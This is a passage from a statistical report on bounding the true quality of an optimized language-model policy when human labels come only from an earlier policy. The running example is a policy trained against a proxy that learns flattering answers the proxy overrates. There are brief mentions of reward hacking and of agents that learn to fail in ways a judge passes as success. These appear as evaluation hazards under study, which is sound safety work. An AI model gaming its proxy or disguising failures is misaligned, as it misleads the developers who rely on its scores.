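So far, an output has counted as covered if the labelling policy could produce it at all. Full softmax sampling can produce every output, so under this definition nothing is uncovered. The bounds therefore use the weight cap from the coverage checks, and an output counts as uncovered if its importance weight exceeds a threshold $M$, whether or not the sample contains labels for it.

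Let $\varepsilon(M)$ be the share of the new policy's outputs with weights above $M$, and $V_M$ the contribution of the others to its average gold score. The same argument gives

$$V_M\le V\le V_M+\varepsilon(M)$$

for every $M$. The developer can estimate the lower end with the usual combined estimator, restricted to outputs below the threshold:

$$\hat V_M=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}f(\tilde y_j)\,\mathbf 1\{w(\tilde y_j)\le M\}+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}w(y_i)\,\mathbf 1\{w(y_i)\le M\}\,\big(g_i-f(y_i)\big).$$

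The interval is valid but no longer sharp, because unlimited labels from the old policy would also provide some information about the outputs above the threshold.

Susmann and colleagues derived bounds of this form for medical treatments, with a threshold $c$ on the probability of receiving each treatment. They call the distance between the lower and upper bounds the identification gap. Lowering $c$ (or raising $M$) shrinks the gap but brings in patients with larger weights, and the sampling error in their formula for the interval's width grows roughly as $1/\sqrt c$. The most useful threshold balances the identification gap against this sampling error.

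The normal tilt at 3 nats shows how this balance works. Under the new policy, $\log w$ is normal with mean 3 and variance 6, so

$$\varepsilon(M)=1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{\log M-3}{\sqrt6}\right),\qquad E_0\big[w^2\,\mathbf 1\{w\le M\}\big]=e^{6}\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\log M-9}{\sqrt6}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose there are 5,000 labels and enough unlabelled outputs to ignore their sampling error. If the proxy's errors are as large as the scale allows, the standard error is at most the square root of the second expression divided by 5,000. The table adds 1.96 standard errors at each end of the interval.

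| Threshold $M$ | Identification gap | Allowance for sampling error | Total width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.59 |
| 100 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| 200 | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.46 |
| 1,000 | 0.06 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| None | 0 | 1.11 | 1.11 |

Without a threshold, the interval is wider than the rating scale. A good threshold narrows it to a little under half the scale, which is still too wide for most decisions. Ten times as many labels would allow a threshold near 1,000 and reduce the width to about 0.21.

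The totals for 100 and 200 are nearly equal, but 100 is the safer choice. About 31 of the 5,000 labels should have weights between 20 and 100, and they represent a quarter of the new policy's outputs. Only about three should have weights between 100 and 200, and they represent another 8%. An average that depends on three labels doesn't follow a normal distribution, so the 1.96 rule may be badly wrong.

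The same caution applies if the proxy is better than this calculation assumes. With typical errors of 0.2, the allowance for sampling error falls to a fifth of its size, and the formula gives a width of only 0.15 at $M=1{,}000$. That width is unreliable because the sample would contain, on average, fewer than two labels with weights between 200 and 1,000, and those labels would represent 12% of the outputs. A developer would do better to choose $M$ by counting the labels near it than by minimizing the formula.

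In the earlier case where one in a thousand old answers was flattering, each flattering answer had a weight of 600. Any threshold between 1 and 600 gives an interval from 0.26 to 0.86, with little sampling error. A threshold of 600 or more makes the upper and lower bounds equal, but the standard error rises to 0.47, which makes the confidence interval wider than the scale. Having one flattering label in a thousand therefore doesn't improve these bounds.

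Clipping makes slightly better use of labels whose weight $w$ exceeds the threshold $M$, by keeping them at weight $M$ instead of dropping them. This covers a fraction $M/w$ of each such output's probability and leaves $1-M/w$ unknown. The clipped estimators discussed earlier went wrong because they implicitly used proxy scores for the unknown part. Here, the unknown part widens the interval instead. For the normal tilt with $M=100$, clipping reduces the gap from 0.26 to 0.16 but increases the sampling error, so the total width falls only from 0.47 to 0.43.

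For best-of-$n$, a threshold may not help, because no weight exceeds $n$. With $n=256$ and 5,000 labels, using every label gives a width of about 0.63, all from sampling error. A threshold below 256 reduces the sampling error but introduces a gap that adds more width than it saves.

Separating the two sources of width also shows how to reduce it. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012) drops heavily weighted data in the same way and reports one interval for poorly explored conditions and another for limited sample size. Collecting more data as before narrows the sample-size interval, but narrowing the exploration interval calls for collecting data differently. For a language model, that means labelling outputs from somewhere other than the old policy.

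### How the bounds perform on medical data

Susmann and colleagues compared their bounds with the standard doubly robust interval on simulated data with a true treatment effect of about 0.23 on a scale from −1 to 1. They generated 5,000 datasets at each sample size and picked ones with at least one weight above 100. At 1,000 patients, the bounds averaged 0.17 wide and detected the effect every time, while the doubly robust interval averaged 1.35 wide and detected it 31% of the time.

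The difference was less one-sided without that selection. At 1,000 patients the median widths were almost equal, at about 0.2, and the doubly robust interval's average width was much larger (0.90) only because some datasets gave extremely wide intervals. At 100 patients the doubly robust interval detected the effect more often, 51% of the time compared with 34%.

They also reanalysed six real datasets. One covered 5,735 critically ill patients, some of whom had a catheter placed in the heart within a day of admission. The doubly robust interval for the effect on 30-day survival ran from −1 to 1. The bounds put the effect between −0.10 and −0.03, which is evidence of harm. In three of the six datasets, the doubly robust interval covered every possible value, while the bounds were 0.02 to 0.08 wide. In another, where many cases lacked overlap, the bounds were 0.74 wide, somewhat wider than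 the doubly robust interval.

The bounds worked well on the catheter data because few patients had extreme treatment probabilities, which Susmann and colleagues say is common in applied research, in their experience. We have much less reason to expect this of an optimized policy, because optimization moves the policy away from the outputs that were labeled. The share of its outputs that the labels don't cover may be a few percent after light training and more than half after heavy training.

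### Confidence intervals for the bounds

The estimated ends of the interval have sampling error, so a confidence interval has to extend past both. The simplest version subtracts 1.96 standard errors from the lower end and adds 1.96 standard errors to the upper end. Each extended end then falls short of the true end at most 2.5% of the time, so the chance that either does is at most 5%.

This is more cautious than necessary if the gap is wide. The true value is a single number and can't be close to both ends at once, so in practice only one of the two errors can occur. Imbens and Manski (the interval in *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies* follows their method) use a multiplier $z$ that depends on the gap $\Delta$ and the standard error $\tau$:

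$$\Phi\!\left(z+\frac{\Delta}{\tau}\right)-\Phi(-z)=0.95.$$

With no gap, $z$ is the usual 1.96. Once the gap exceeds about two standard errors, $z$ is 1.645, which reduces the allowance for sampling error by 16%. The resulting interval contains the true average at least 95% of the time in large samples, although it contains the whole range of possible values less often.

For the running example, with 1,000 labels and 10,000 unlabelled outputs, the 95% interval is about 0.25 to 0.87. The combined estimator gave 0.82 to 0.84 on the same data. Almost all of the extra width is the 0.60 that the combined estimator treated as known.

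To claim an improvement, the developer must show that the lower end of the confidence interval, not just the estimated bound, exceeds the old policy's average. For the normal tilt with 5,000 labels and $M=100$, the gap is 0.26 and the one-sided allowance is about 0.09. If the old policy averages 0.56, the covered outputs would have to average about 0.87. Since the same labels estimate both averages, a careful analysis would compute the standard error of the difference directly.

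Choosing $M$ after seeing the results creates another problem. The narrowest of many intervals tends to be one where chance has pushed the lower end up or the upper end down, so it misses the true value more often than 5% of the time. Susmann and colleagues correct for this with a bootstrap (a method that simulates sampling error by randomly perturbing the data):

1. Multiply each patient's contribution to the estimates by a random number with mean 0 and variance 1, using the same numbers at every threshold.
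2. Record the largest error at any threshold, in standard errors, counting only errors that would make an interval too narrow.
3. Repeat many times and use the 95th percentile of these largest errors in place of 1.96.

With 162 combinations of settings, the multiplier rose only to about 2.1, because estimates at neighbouring thresholds have similar errors. The analyst can take the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit as the bounds, even if they come from different thresholds, because every interval is meant to contain the same true value.

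Susmann and colleagues also replace the sharp cutoff with a gradual one. In medical data the treatment probabilities are estimates, and a small error can move a patient across the threshold. Their method counts patients just inside the cutoff as partly uncovered, which can only widen the bounds. A gradual cutoff would also suit language models, whose computed weights can be noisy, but it doesn't protect against weights that are wrong by a large factor.

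A language-model developer can avoid the correction by choosing $M$ from a separate batch of unlabelled answers before looking at any gold scores, and then using the ordinary multiplier. This is possible because the identification gap and the average squared weight depend only on the weights.

### What a bounded score leaves out

A win rate, the share of comparisons in which raters prefer the policy's answer, lies between 0 and 1. An average of ratings on a fixed scale likewise lies within the limits of that scale. The bounds have to use these limits rather than the lowest and highest scores seen so far. In the running example, the lowest average among labelled answer types is 0.5. Using 0.5 as the minimum for flattering answers would raise the lower bound to $0.26+0.60\times0.5=0.56$, which excludes the true value of 0.38.

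Many harms have no natural maximum. Suppose we want to estimate how much money users lose on average by following a model's advice. An uncovered answer with a probability of one in a million and a loss of a billion dollars adds \$1,000 to the average loss, and the labelled data can't rule out such an answer or a worse one. If losses are never negative, the labels still give a lower bound on the average loss, but they give no upper bound whenever the uncovered share is above zero.

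*Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* notes that bounds on quantiles don't require a limited range. With 10% of outputs uncovered, the median loss must lie between the 44th and 56th percentiles of losses among the covered outputs, however extreme the rest are. But this works only when most outputs are covered. With 60% uncovered, as in the running example, the median could be anything. The median also gives little information about rare disasters.

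Susmann and colleagues suggest limiting the tail of the loss distribution instead. If losses are non-negative and the probability that a loss exceeds $t$ is below $1/t^2$ for every $t$ above some $b$, then the average loss can't exceed $b+1/b$. However, the developer would have to justify this condition for the outputs that nobody has rated.

Scoring harm on a bounded scale makes it possible to bound the average, but it hides severity. A useless answer and a dangerous one may both get a gold score of 0, and an uncovered share of 1% can change the average gold score by at most 0.01, whichever kind of answer it contains. Bounding the rate of dangerous answers separately is stricter. The upper bound on that rate is the rate among covered outputs multiplied by their share, plus the uncovered share $\varepsilon$. To show that fewer than one answer in 10,000 is dangerous, a developer would need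 an uncovered share below one in 10,000, even if no covered output is dangerous.

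## Narrowing the bounds with assumptions about the unlabelled region

In the running example, the worst-case interval of 0.26 to 0.86 is wide because flattering answers could have any average gold score from 0 to 1. A developer can narrow it by assuming something about the answers that nobody has rated. If their expected gold scores all lie between $\ell$ and $u$, then

$$V_C+\varepsilon\,\ell\;\le\;V\;\le\;V_C+\varepsilon\,u.$$

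Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, prove a version of this for AI agents, where the gold score is 1 if the agent completed its task and 0 otherwise. In their worked example, the labels don't cover 20% of an agent's attempts, and the covered attempts contribute 0.445 to its success rate. The worst-case interval is 0.445 to 0.645, and the true success rate is 0.525. Assuming a success rate between 0.3 and 0.6 on the uncovered attempts narrows the interval to 0.505 to 0.565. Extrapolating from the short attempts gives 0.431, which is impossible because the covered attempts alone contribute 0.445.

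Each assumption below gives values for $\ell$ and $u$. In the running example, we can check those values against the flattering answers' true average of 0.2.

### Smoothness

A smoothness assumption says that similar answers have similar quality. Given some distance $d$ between outputs, the expected gold score changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance:

$$|m(y)-m(y')|\le L\,d(y,y').$$

Every rated answer then limits the possible scores of every unrated one, and the limits are tighter for answers that are close together.

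In a one-dimensional example, the distance between two answers is the difference in their proxy scores. Flattering answers (0.95) are 0.2 away from polished ones (0.75) and 0.4 away from plain ones (0.55). With $L=1$, the polished answers' gold score of 0.7 limits the flattering answers' gold score to between 0.5 and 0.9. The plain answers' gold score of 0.5 limits it to between 0.1 and 0.9, which doesn't narrow the range further. The true average $V$ would then lie between $0.26+0.60\times0.5=0.56$ and $0.26+0.60\times0.9=0.80$.

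| $L$ | Possible scores of flattering answers | Interval for $V$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.56 to 0.80 |
| 1.5 | 0.4 to 1 | 0.50 to 0.86 |
| 2.5 | 0.2 to 1 | 0.38 to 0.86 |
| 3.5 or more | 0 to 1 | 0.26 to 0.86 |

The gold score rises by 0.2 between plain and polished answers, which are 0.2 apart, so the labels rule out any $L$ below 1. They are consistent with $L=1$, but the interval for $L=1$ excludes the true value of 0.38. The true $L$ is 2.5, because the gold score falls by 0.5 between polished and flattering answers, which are also 0.2 apart.

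Khan and colleagues compute such bounds for data with many features. They first fit a model $\hat m$ of the gold score on the covered outputs. A linear program (an optimization with a linear objective and linear constraints) then assigns a score $t_i$ to every output and makes the uncovered ones as low as possible:

$$\min_t\ \frac1N\sum_{j\ \text{uncovered}}t_j\quad\text{subject to}\quad |t_i-t_k|\le L\,d(y_i,y_k),\quad t_i=\hat m(y_i)\ \text{if } i \text{ is covered},\quad 0\le t_i\le1.$$

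A second program makes them as high as possible. (The objective here is for answers sampled from the optimized policy.) With $n$ outputs there are about $n^2$ constraints, and a general solver could need on the order of $n^5$ steps. But the programs have a simple solution because uncovered outputs never tighten each other's limits. Suppose $L=0.1$, and a covered answer with a score of 0.7 sits at position 0 on a line, with uncovered answers at positions 1 and 2. The covered answer limits them to at least 0.6 and 0.5. Going through the first uncovered answer to reach the second gives $0.6-0.1=0.5$ again. By the triangle inequality, the indirect route can never give a tighter limit than the direct one. The lower bound is therefore

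$$\hat V^-=\hat V_C+\frac1N\sum_{j\ \text{uncovered}}\max\Big(0,\ \max_{i\ \text{covered}}\big[\hat m(y_i)-L\,d(y_j,y_i)\big]\Big),$$

which takes only about $n^2$ steps. If the fitted model is accurate wherever there are labels, this converges to the best bound that the smoothness assumption allows.

Convergence is slow when there are many features. Khan and colleagues prove that with $d$ features the mean squared error shrinks no faster than $n^{-2/(d+2)}$, so halving the typical error takes about $2^{d+2}$ times as much data. With five features that is 128 times as much, and text embeddings usually have hundreds of features. The slow rate also rules out the standard confidence intervals, and Khan and colleagues leave constructing valid ones to future work.

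Their first experiment turned a dataset of 1,299 yeast proteins, each with eight features and one of four class labels, into an evaluation problem. The new policy guessed a protein's class using the probabilities from a logistic regression, and the old policy used the same probabilities with any below 0.05 set to zero. The table shows how often the interval, widened by 0.01 at each end, contained the new policy's true accuracy.

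| $L$ | 1,000 samples | 5,000 samples | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 60% | 86% | 10% |
| 5 | 71% | 93% | 98% |
| No smoothness assumption | 75% | 96% | 99% |

The figures for $L=1$ and $L=2$ are low because the fitted model often changed faster than $L$ allowed, so the program had no solution. For $L=2$ this happened in 0.5% of runs with 5,000 samples and in 89% of runs with 10,000. A value of $L$ that looks safe can therefore fail with more data, even within the covered region.

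The second experiment used one hour of clicks on news articles that Yahoo's front page had shown at random. Khan and colleagues kept only the visits that a more selective policy could have produced, and used them to evaluate four less selective policies. Between 4.3% and 16.8% of the data points were uncovered. With $L=1$, the smoothness bounds were 74% to 92% narrower than the worst-case bounds. The random traffic also provided a direct estimate of each policy's click rate. The fitted model's predictions, used without bounds, were too high, but with larger values of $L$, the bounds consistently overlapped the direct estimate's confidence interval.

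The bounds were narrow in this experiment because the uncovered users differed from the covered ones by at most 0.25 on the feature that determined coverage, which ranged from 0 to 1. Distances were even shorter in *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies*. For one large conference, the median distance from an uncovered reviewer-paper pair to the nearest observed pair was 0.0011. Even with $L=30$, which fewer than 10% of observed comparisons violated, a reviewer's expertise, scored from 0 to 5, could differ by at most 0.033 over that distance.

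An optimized policy's outputs are likely to be much further from the labelled examples. Training can also move the policy into regions where quality changes abruptly. An answer that cites a real study and one that cites an invented study may have nearly identical embeddings but very different gold scores. If the proxy rewards citations without checking them, the policy has no incentive to cite the real study.

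### Why the labels cannot determine L

The steepest change between labelled answers gives only a lower limit on $L$, because $L$ is the steepest change anywhere in the space (*A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound*, 2026). Without data from the whole space, an analyst can construct a lower confidence limit for $L$ but no upper one. Khan and colleagues add that the lower limit depends on the fitted model, and that the gold score may change much faster where there are no labels.

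Estimating smoothness is hard even with labels everywhere because a function can look smoother in a finite sample than it is, as *Honest adaptive confidence bands and self-similar functions* (2011) points out. *Adaptive confidence intervals for regression functions under shape constraints* (2013) shows that an interval valid for rough functions can't shrink to the length that smoothness would allow, even when the function is smooth. The developer therefore has to choose $L$ from knowledge of the problem.

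Assuming that the proxy's error is smooth, as Xiang and colleagues do, doesn't avoid the difficulty. In the running example, the proxy scores both plain and polished answers 0.05 too high, so the labels are consistent with a constant error, even though the proxy scores the unlabelled flattering answers 0.75 too high.

### Monotonicity

We can also assume that a higher proxy score never means a lower expected gold score. An uncovered answer's expected gold score is then at least that of any covered answer with a lower proxy score, and at most that of any covered answer with a higher one. This assumption doesn't require a distance measure or a value of $L$.

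In the running example, flattering answers have the highest proxy score, so their average gold score must be at least 0.7, the average for polished answers. No covered answer has a higher proxy score, so the upper limit stays at 1. The interval runs from $0.26+0.60\times0.7=0.68$ to $0.26+0.60\times1=0.86$. It lies entirely above the old policy's 0.56, so the developer would conclude that training had helped, when it had lowered quality to 0.38. The developer could not detect the error from the labelled answers, because the polished ones have both higher proxy scores and higher gold scores than the plain ones.

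Assuming monotonicity is especially risky for optimized policies. They produce answers with higher proxy scores than most or all of the labelled answers, and there the assumption mainly raises the lower limit, which a developer needs in order to claim an improvement.

Best-of-$n$ sampling is a direct test of monotonicity, the assumption that expected gold scores never fall as proxy scores rise. Raising $n$ shifts the kept answers toward higher proxy scores, so if monotonicity held, the average gold score could never fall as $n$ grew. It did fall in Gao and colleagues' experiments, so monotonicity was false for at least some of their prompts. The decline was smaller with better proxies, which suggests that monotonicity holds over a wider range of scores for those proxies.

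Checks on labelled data can't show whether an assumption holds in the unlabelled region. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies* assumed that a reviewer with higher bids and closer subject expertise gives a review at least as good. In comparisons of observed reviewer-paper pairings where one was higher on some measures and lower on none, 76% to 80% were consistent with this assumption. Individual ratings are noisy, so the exceptions don't refute the assumption for expected scores. But the comparisons include only pairings that the old assignment method could produce.

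A developer can combine monotonicity with smoothness. With $L=1$, flattering answers would have to score between 0.7 and 0.9, and the interval would be 0.68 to 0.80. Khan and colleagues show that their simple solution does not always work for this combination, so the developer has to solve the linear programs numerically.

### A cap on the proxy's average error

Suppose the proxy's average error on uncovered outputs is at most $\delta$ in either direction. Let $\bar f_U$ be the average proxy score of those outputs. Their average gold score is then between $\bar f_U-\delta$ and $\bar f_U+\delta$, so

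$$V_C+\varepsilon(\bar f_U-\delta)\;\le\;V\;\le\;V_C+\varepsilon(\bar f_U+\delta).$$

The width of the bounds is $2\delta\varepsilon$, or less if one end would fall outside the rating scale. Large errors on individual answers don't matter if they cancel on average.

In the running example, the interval is centred on the combined estimate, $0.26+0.60\times0.95=0.83$. With $\delta=0.05$, the size of the error on labelled answers, the interval is 0.80 to 0.86. With $\delta=0.2$ it is 0.71 to 0.86; the upper end stays at 0.86 because no answer can score above 1. The interval includes the true value of 0.38 only if $\delta$ is at least 0.75.

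The right $\delta$ depends on how far training has gone. In the earlier case where the proxy is the gold score plus independent normal noise, the average error grows in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. A cap that was right at 1 nat would be half the size needed at 4 nats. This case leaves out reward hacking, which can make the error grow much faster.

Agreement among several judges does not by itself justify a small $\delta$, because the judges may share the same errors. For example, judges that all overrate flattering answers would agree on scores that are too high. Ameur and colleagues prove that three judges can be enough to determine an agent's success rate without any human labels, if each is better than chance and their errors are independent given the attempt and its true outcome. But they cite an earlier analysis that found substantial dependence between real judges,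 two of which shared the same underlying model. In their simulations, stronger dependence raised the average error of the three-judge estimate from 0.009 to 0.034.

Ameur and colleagues allow for dependence by setting a limit on it. They stress that this limit must come from outside the judges' own scores, such as from new human ratings or a range chosen in advance. Without such a source, they recommend reporting how the result changes as the limit varies. The same advice makes sense for $\delta$.

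### Transport

Transport, the assumption that the old policy's correction is also right on average for the new policy, is the strongest of the four. It reduces the interval to a single number, 0.80 in the running example.

Landesberg and Narayan correct judge scores with a more flexible fitted curve $h$, which predicts an answer's gold score from its judge score and, optionally, its length. The error of the resulting estimate equals the average difference between gold and predicted scores under the new policy, $E_\pi[g-h]$. The transport assumption requires only that this average be zero, so overrated answers can offset underrated ones. Rating a small sample of the new policy's answers tests the assumption directly.

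In their benchmark, the curve passed this test for three of the four other policies and failed for the deliberately unhelpful one, overstating its quality by 0.31. Landesberg and Narayan say the failure didn't affect the ranking, because the unhelpful policy's corrected value of about 0.48 was still well below the others' 0.75. This reasoning seems mistaken, because a developer who skipped the test would rank policies by their uncorrected values. If 0.48 is the corrected value, the uncorrected one was about 0.79, which would put the unhelpful policy first. The method's high ranking accuracy suggests that 0.48 was the uncorrected value and the true one was near 0.17.

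Transport also failed in a less extreme case. GPT-4o-mini judged its own solutions to MBPP, a set of short Python programming problems, and unit tests provided the gold scores. The calibrated scores were 0.065 too high on average, an error larger than many of the improvements developers want to measure. Landesberg and Narayan attribute this error to models' preference for their own outputs.

A correction can fail even if the judge treats each output the same way whoever wrote it. Ameur and colleagues study judges that give pass-or-fail verdicts. A common correction uses the judge's sensitivity $s_0$ (the share of real successes it passes) and specificity $t_0$ (the share of real failures it fails), both measured on old attempts. If these rates are $s$ and $t$ for a new agent with true success rate $\theta$, the corrected estimate is wrong by

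$$\frac{\theta(s-s_0)+(1-\theta)(t_0-t)}{s_0+t_0-1}.$$

Suppose $s_0=0.85$, $t_0=0.9$ and $\theta=0.5$. If the new agent has learned to fail in ways that look like success, the judge's specificity might drop from 0.9 to 0.5, and the estimate would be 0.27 too high. In a simulated benchmark of four agents, this correction was wrong by up to 0.245 and never ranked all four correctly in 250 attempts.

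Calibration curves have a further weakness because, with an imperfect judge, the expected gold score at a given judge score depends on how common good answers are. Landesberg and Narayan show this on pairs of chatbot answers, where the gold score recorded whether the first answer won. The first answer won 51% of the pairs in the test data. When it won 30% of the pairs used for calibration, the estimate was 0.14 too low, and when it won 70%, 0.14 too high. The correction based on sensitivity and specificity was nearly unbiased in both cases. Optimization can change both how common good answers are and how often the judge misjudges them, so neither correction is safe by default.

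### Why scoring new answers is said to need no overlap

Landesberg and Narayan recommend generating new answers from the policy being evaluated, scoring them with the judge, and averaging the calibrated scores. They say this requires no overlap assumption, which is true of overlap between texts because the method uses no importance weights and so never divides by the old policy's probabilities. It needs no further assumptions about transport if humans label a random sample of the new answers.

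If the labels come only from the old policy, the labelled answers must cover the range of judge scores that the new policy's answers receive, but the texts themselves need not overlap. Answers with the same score must also be equally good on average under both policies, unless the differences happen to cancel out.

The running example fails the first requirement. The calibration curve maps a proxy score of 0.55 to 0.5 and 0.75 to 0.7, but has no data at 0.95. Landesberg and Narayan use a type of curve that stays flat beyond the last labelled score, which would assign 0.7 to flattering answers and make the estimate 0.68. They suggest reporting only rankings and bounds until there are labels in the missing range.

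If flattering answers had a proxy score of 0.75, the same as polished ones, the labels would cover every score and the estimate would still be 0.68. But answers with that score would average 0.7 in true quality under the old policy and only 0.37 under the new one, because two thirds of the new policy's would be flattering. Detecting this drop would require labels on the new policy's answers.

There is evidence that proxies can work on answers unlike the labelled ones. The larger model passed the transport test even though only 19% of the old policy's answers were typical of the larger model. A judge that recognizes a correct answer in one style may well recognize it in another, so a lack of overlap between the two policies' texts doesn't imply that the proxy is wrong.

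However, the three policies that passed differed from the old one for reasons unrelated to the judge's mistakes, whereas optimization favours answers that the judge overrates. The three passes are therefore weak evidence about an optimized policy. They are weaker still because one language model was predicting another's ratings, and the two may share mistakes that people would notice.

Fitting several models to the same labels can reveal some bad extrapolation. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies* tried six kinds of model on data from a small workshop. Their predictions were similar for assignments close to the original ones but differed significantly for assignments that the data covered poorly. When predictions differ, at least some of the models are extrapolating badly, but models with similar predictions can all be wrong.

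### Breakdown analysis

The labels can't justify any particular $L$ or $\delta$, so it helps to work backwards from the conclusion. The analyst fixes a conclusion, considers assumptions ranging from very strong to none at all, and finds the weakest one under which the conclusion still holds. Masten and Poirier (2017), in *Inference on Breakdown Frontiers*, call this breakdown analysis and trace the idea to Horowitz and Manski (1995).

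For the conclusion that training helped, the new policy's average must exceed the old policy's average $V_0$. Let $s$ be the average gold score of uncovered outputs. The condition is

$$V_C+\varepsilon s>V_0\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad s>\frac{V_0-V_C}{\varepsilon}.$$

In the running example, the threshold is $(0.56-0.26)/0.60=0.5$. Training helped only if flattering answers average above 0.5, which means the proxy overstates them by less than 0.45. This second figure is also the estimated improvement divided by the uncovered share, $(0.83-0.56)/0.60=0.45$. The same division shows why light training is easier to evaluate. If the estimated improvement is 0.06 and only 5% of outputs are uncovered, the proxy would have to overstate those outputs by at least 1.2 for training not to have helped, which is impossible on a scale from 0 to 1.

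The table compares what each assumption would need to be for the conclusion to hold with what the labels show and what is true.

| Assumption | Training helped if | On labelled answers | On flattering answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothness | $L$ is below 1 | $L$ is at least 1 | $L$ is 2.5 |
| Monotonicity | it holds | it holds | it fails |
| Error cap | overstatement is below 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.75 |

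In *Salvaging Falsified Instrumental Variable Models* (2018), the useful assumptions are those weak enough to be consistent with the data and strong enough to support the conclusion. No value of $L$ in the smoothness row meets both conditions, so smoothness in the proxy score can't support the claim that training helped.

Khan and colleagues recommend using $L$ in this way instead of choosing one value in advance. In the Yahoo experiment, one policy's click rate is at least 4.5% if $L$ is at most 0.5. The developer can then ask whether that much smoothness is plausible.

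With two doubtful assumptions, the breakdown point becomes a curve, which Masten and Poirier call the breakdown frontier. Suppose the covered answers may also have become worse by an average of $\eta$, perhaps because the new policy's plain answers are less careful than the old one's. If the proxy overstates flattering answers by $\delta$, the new policy's average is $0.83-0.40\eta-0.60\delta$, and training helped if

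$$0.40\,\eta+0.60\,\delta<0.27.$$

With $\eta=0$ this gives the earlier limit of 0.45 for $\delta$. With $\eta=0.15$ the limit falls to 0.35.

The breakdown point is a single number even when the data do not determine the policy's true quality, so ordinary statistical methods can give it a confidence limit. Masten and Poirier use a one-sided limit because the risk is overstating how much error the conclusion can withstand. With 1,000 labels and 10,000 unlabelled outputs, the 95% limit in the running example is about 0.43.

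Whether an overstatement of 0.43 is plausible is a matter of judgment. It is more than eight times the error on labelled answers, so a developer who expected the proxy to behave as before would feel safe. But training has moved 60% of the policy's outputs to a type that the proxy scores at 0.95, which should make the developer much less confident.

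## Collecting labels from the new policy

A developer who can sample from the optimized policy can learn how people rate its flattering answers by cheaply generating answers and sending a random sample of them to raters. The labelled and unlabelled outputs then come from the same policy, so every importance weight is 1 and overlap holds by design. Zou and colleagues call this setting "missing completely at random" because whether an output has a label is unrelated to its text or quality. The unweighted correction is then unbiased without assumptions about smoothness, monotonicity or transport, and the developer doesn't need either model's probabilities.

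Unlabelled outputs can be a poor substitute for new labels. Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, trained reward models on ratings of short argument fragments and tested them on long student essays. The models' predictions correlated at 0.52 with the essays' true ratings. Adapting the models with unlabelled essays raised the correlation to 0.58, but training on rated essays raised it to 0.86. Adding the fragment ratings to the essay ratings made almost no difference. The gap was much smaller when the new data were translations of the old kind of text, so the value of new labels depends on how different the new outputs are.

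### How many labels a random sample needs

Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error that holds for any distribution of scores between 0 and 1. If $\bar g$ is the average of $n$ independent gold scores, then

$$P\big(|\bar g-V|\ge h\big)\le 2e^{-2nh^2}.$$

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives a 95% margin of $h=\sqrt{\log 40/(2n)}$, or about $1.36/\sqrt n$. The normal approximation gives a narrower margin that depends on the standard deviation of the scores. In the running example, with a standard deviation of 0.2 within each type of answer, the optimized policy's gold scores have an overall standard deviation of 0.30.

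| Random labels | Margin for any distribution | Normal margin in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| 200 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 1,000 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

If 100 new labels averaged 0.38, the distribution-free interval would be 0.24 to 0.52. The whole interval is below the old policy's 0.56, so 100 labels would be enough to show that training had lowered quality, which no number of labels from the old policy could have shown.

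The proxy may no longer make the estimate more precise. Better answers had higher proxy scores under the labelling policy, but under the optimized policy the most common answers have the highest proxy score and the lowest gold score, so the two scores are negatively correlated. With 100 new labels, the standard error is 0.030 for the average of the labels alone and 0.040 for the proxy average plus correction.

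Zou and colleagues show how to avoid this loss by multiplying the proxy by a coefficient $\omega$:

$$\hat V_\omega=\frac{\omega}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}f(\tilde y_j)+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(g_i-\omega f(y_i)\big).$$

When unlabelled outputs are plentiful, the best coefficient is the covariance of the gold and proxy scores divided by the variance of the proxy score. In large samples, an estimator that uses this coefficient is at least as precise as the labels alone. Here the best coefficient is −1.33, which reduces the standard error to 0.024. Although the proxy ranks the types of answer badly, it is still useful because it distinguishes them.

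Developers often want to retrain the proxy on the new labels as well. Song and colleagues warn against computing the correction from the same labels that trained the proxy, because the proxy's errors on those outputs are unusually small, which makes the interval too narrow. Developers can set some labels aside for the correction, or split the labels into groups and score each group with a proxy trained on the others.

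Fitting a proxy also adds uncertainty. In simulations by Landesberg and Narayan, nominal 95% intervals that ignored this uncertainty contained the true value only 15% to 52% of the time. Refitting the calibration curve on 2,000 resampled datasets and scoring each labelled answer with a curve fitted without that answer raised coverage to between 93% and 99%.

### Labelling only the uncovered region

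If the old labels are still good for plain and polished answers, the developer can spend the whole budget on labeling flattering ones. The average of 100 such labels has a distribution-free margin of 0.136. Flattering answers make up 60% of outputs, so this contributes $0.60\times0.136$, or about 0.08, to the margin for the whole policy. The identification gap of 0.60 becomes an interval about 0.16 wide, before sampling error in the covered part. If the new labels averaged 0.2, the interval would run from 0.30 to 0.46.

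The width is $2\varepsilon h$, so the saving is largest when the uncovered share $\varepsilon$ is small. If 5% of outputs are uncovered, labeling 100 of them would reduce the width from 0.05 to 0.014.

Even fewer labels may be enough to show whether training helped. By the earlier breakdown analysis, it helped only if flattering answers average more than 0.5. Under the one-sided Hoeffding inequality, a 95% limit with margin $h$ requires $n\ge\log(20)/(2h^2)$ labels. If the labels averaged 0.2, a margin of 0.3 would suffice, so 17 labels would be enough to reject an average above 0.5, ignoring the small sampling error in the covered part.

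This approach depends on correctly separating the answers that the old labels cover from those they don't. If the weights or the grouping of answers are wrong, some answers counted as covered may have no relevant labels, and nobody will rate them in the new batch either. A random sample of all the policy's answers avoids this problem, so a cautious developer might spend part of the budget on one to check that the old labels still hold for the answers they are supposed to cover.

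### Directing labels at uncertain outputs

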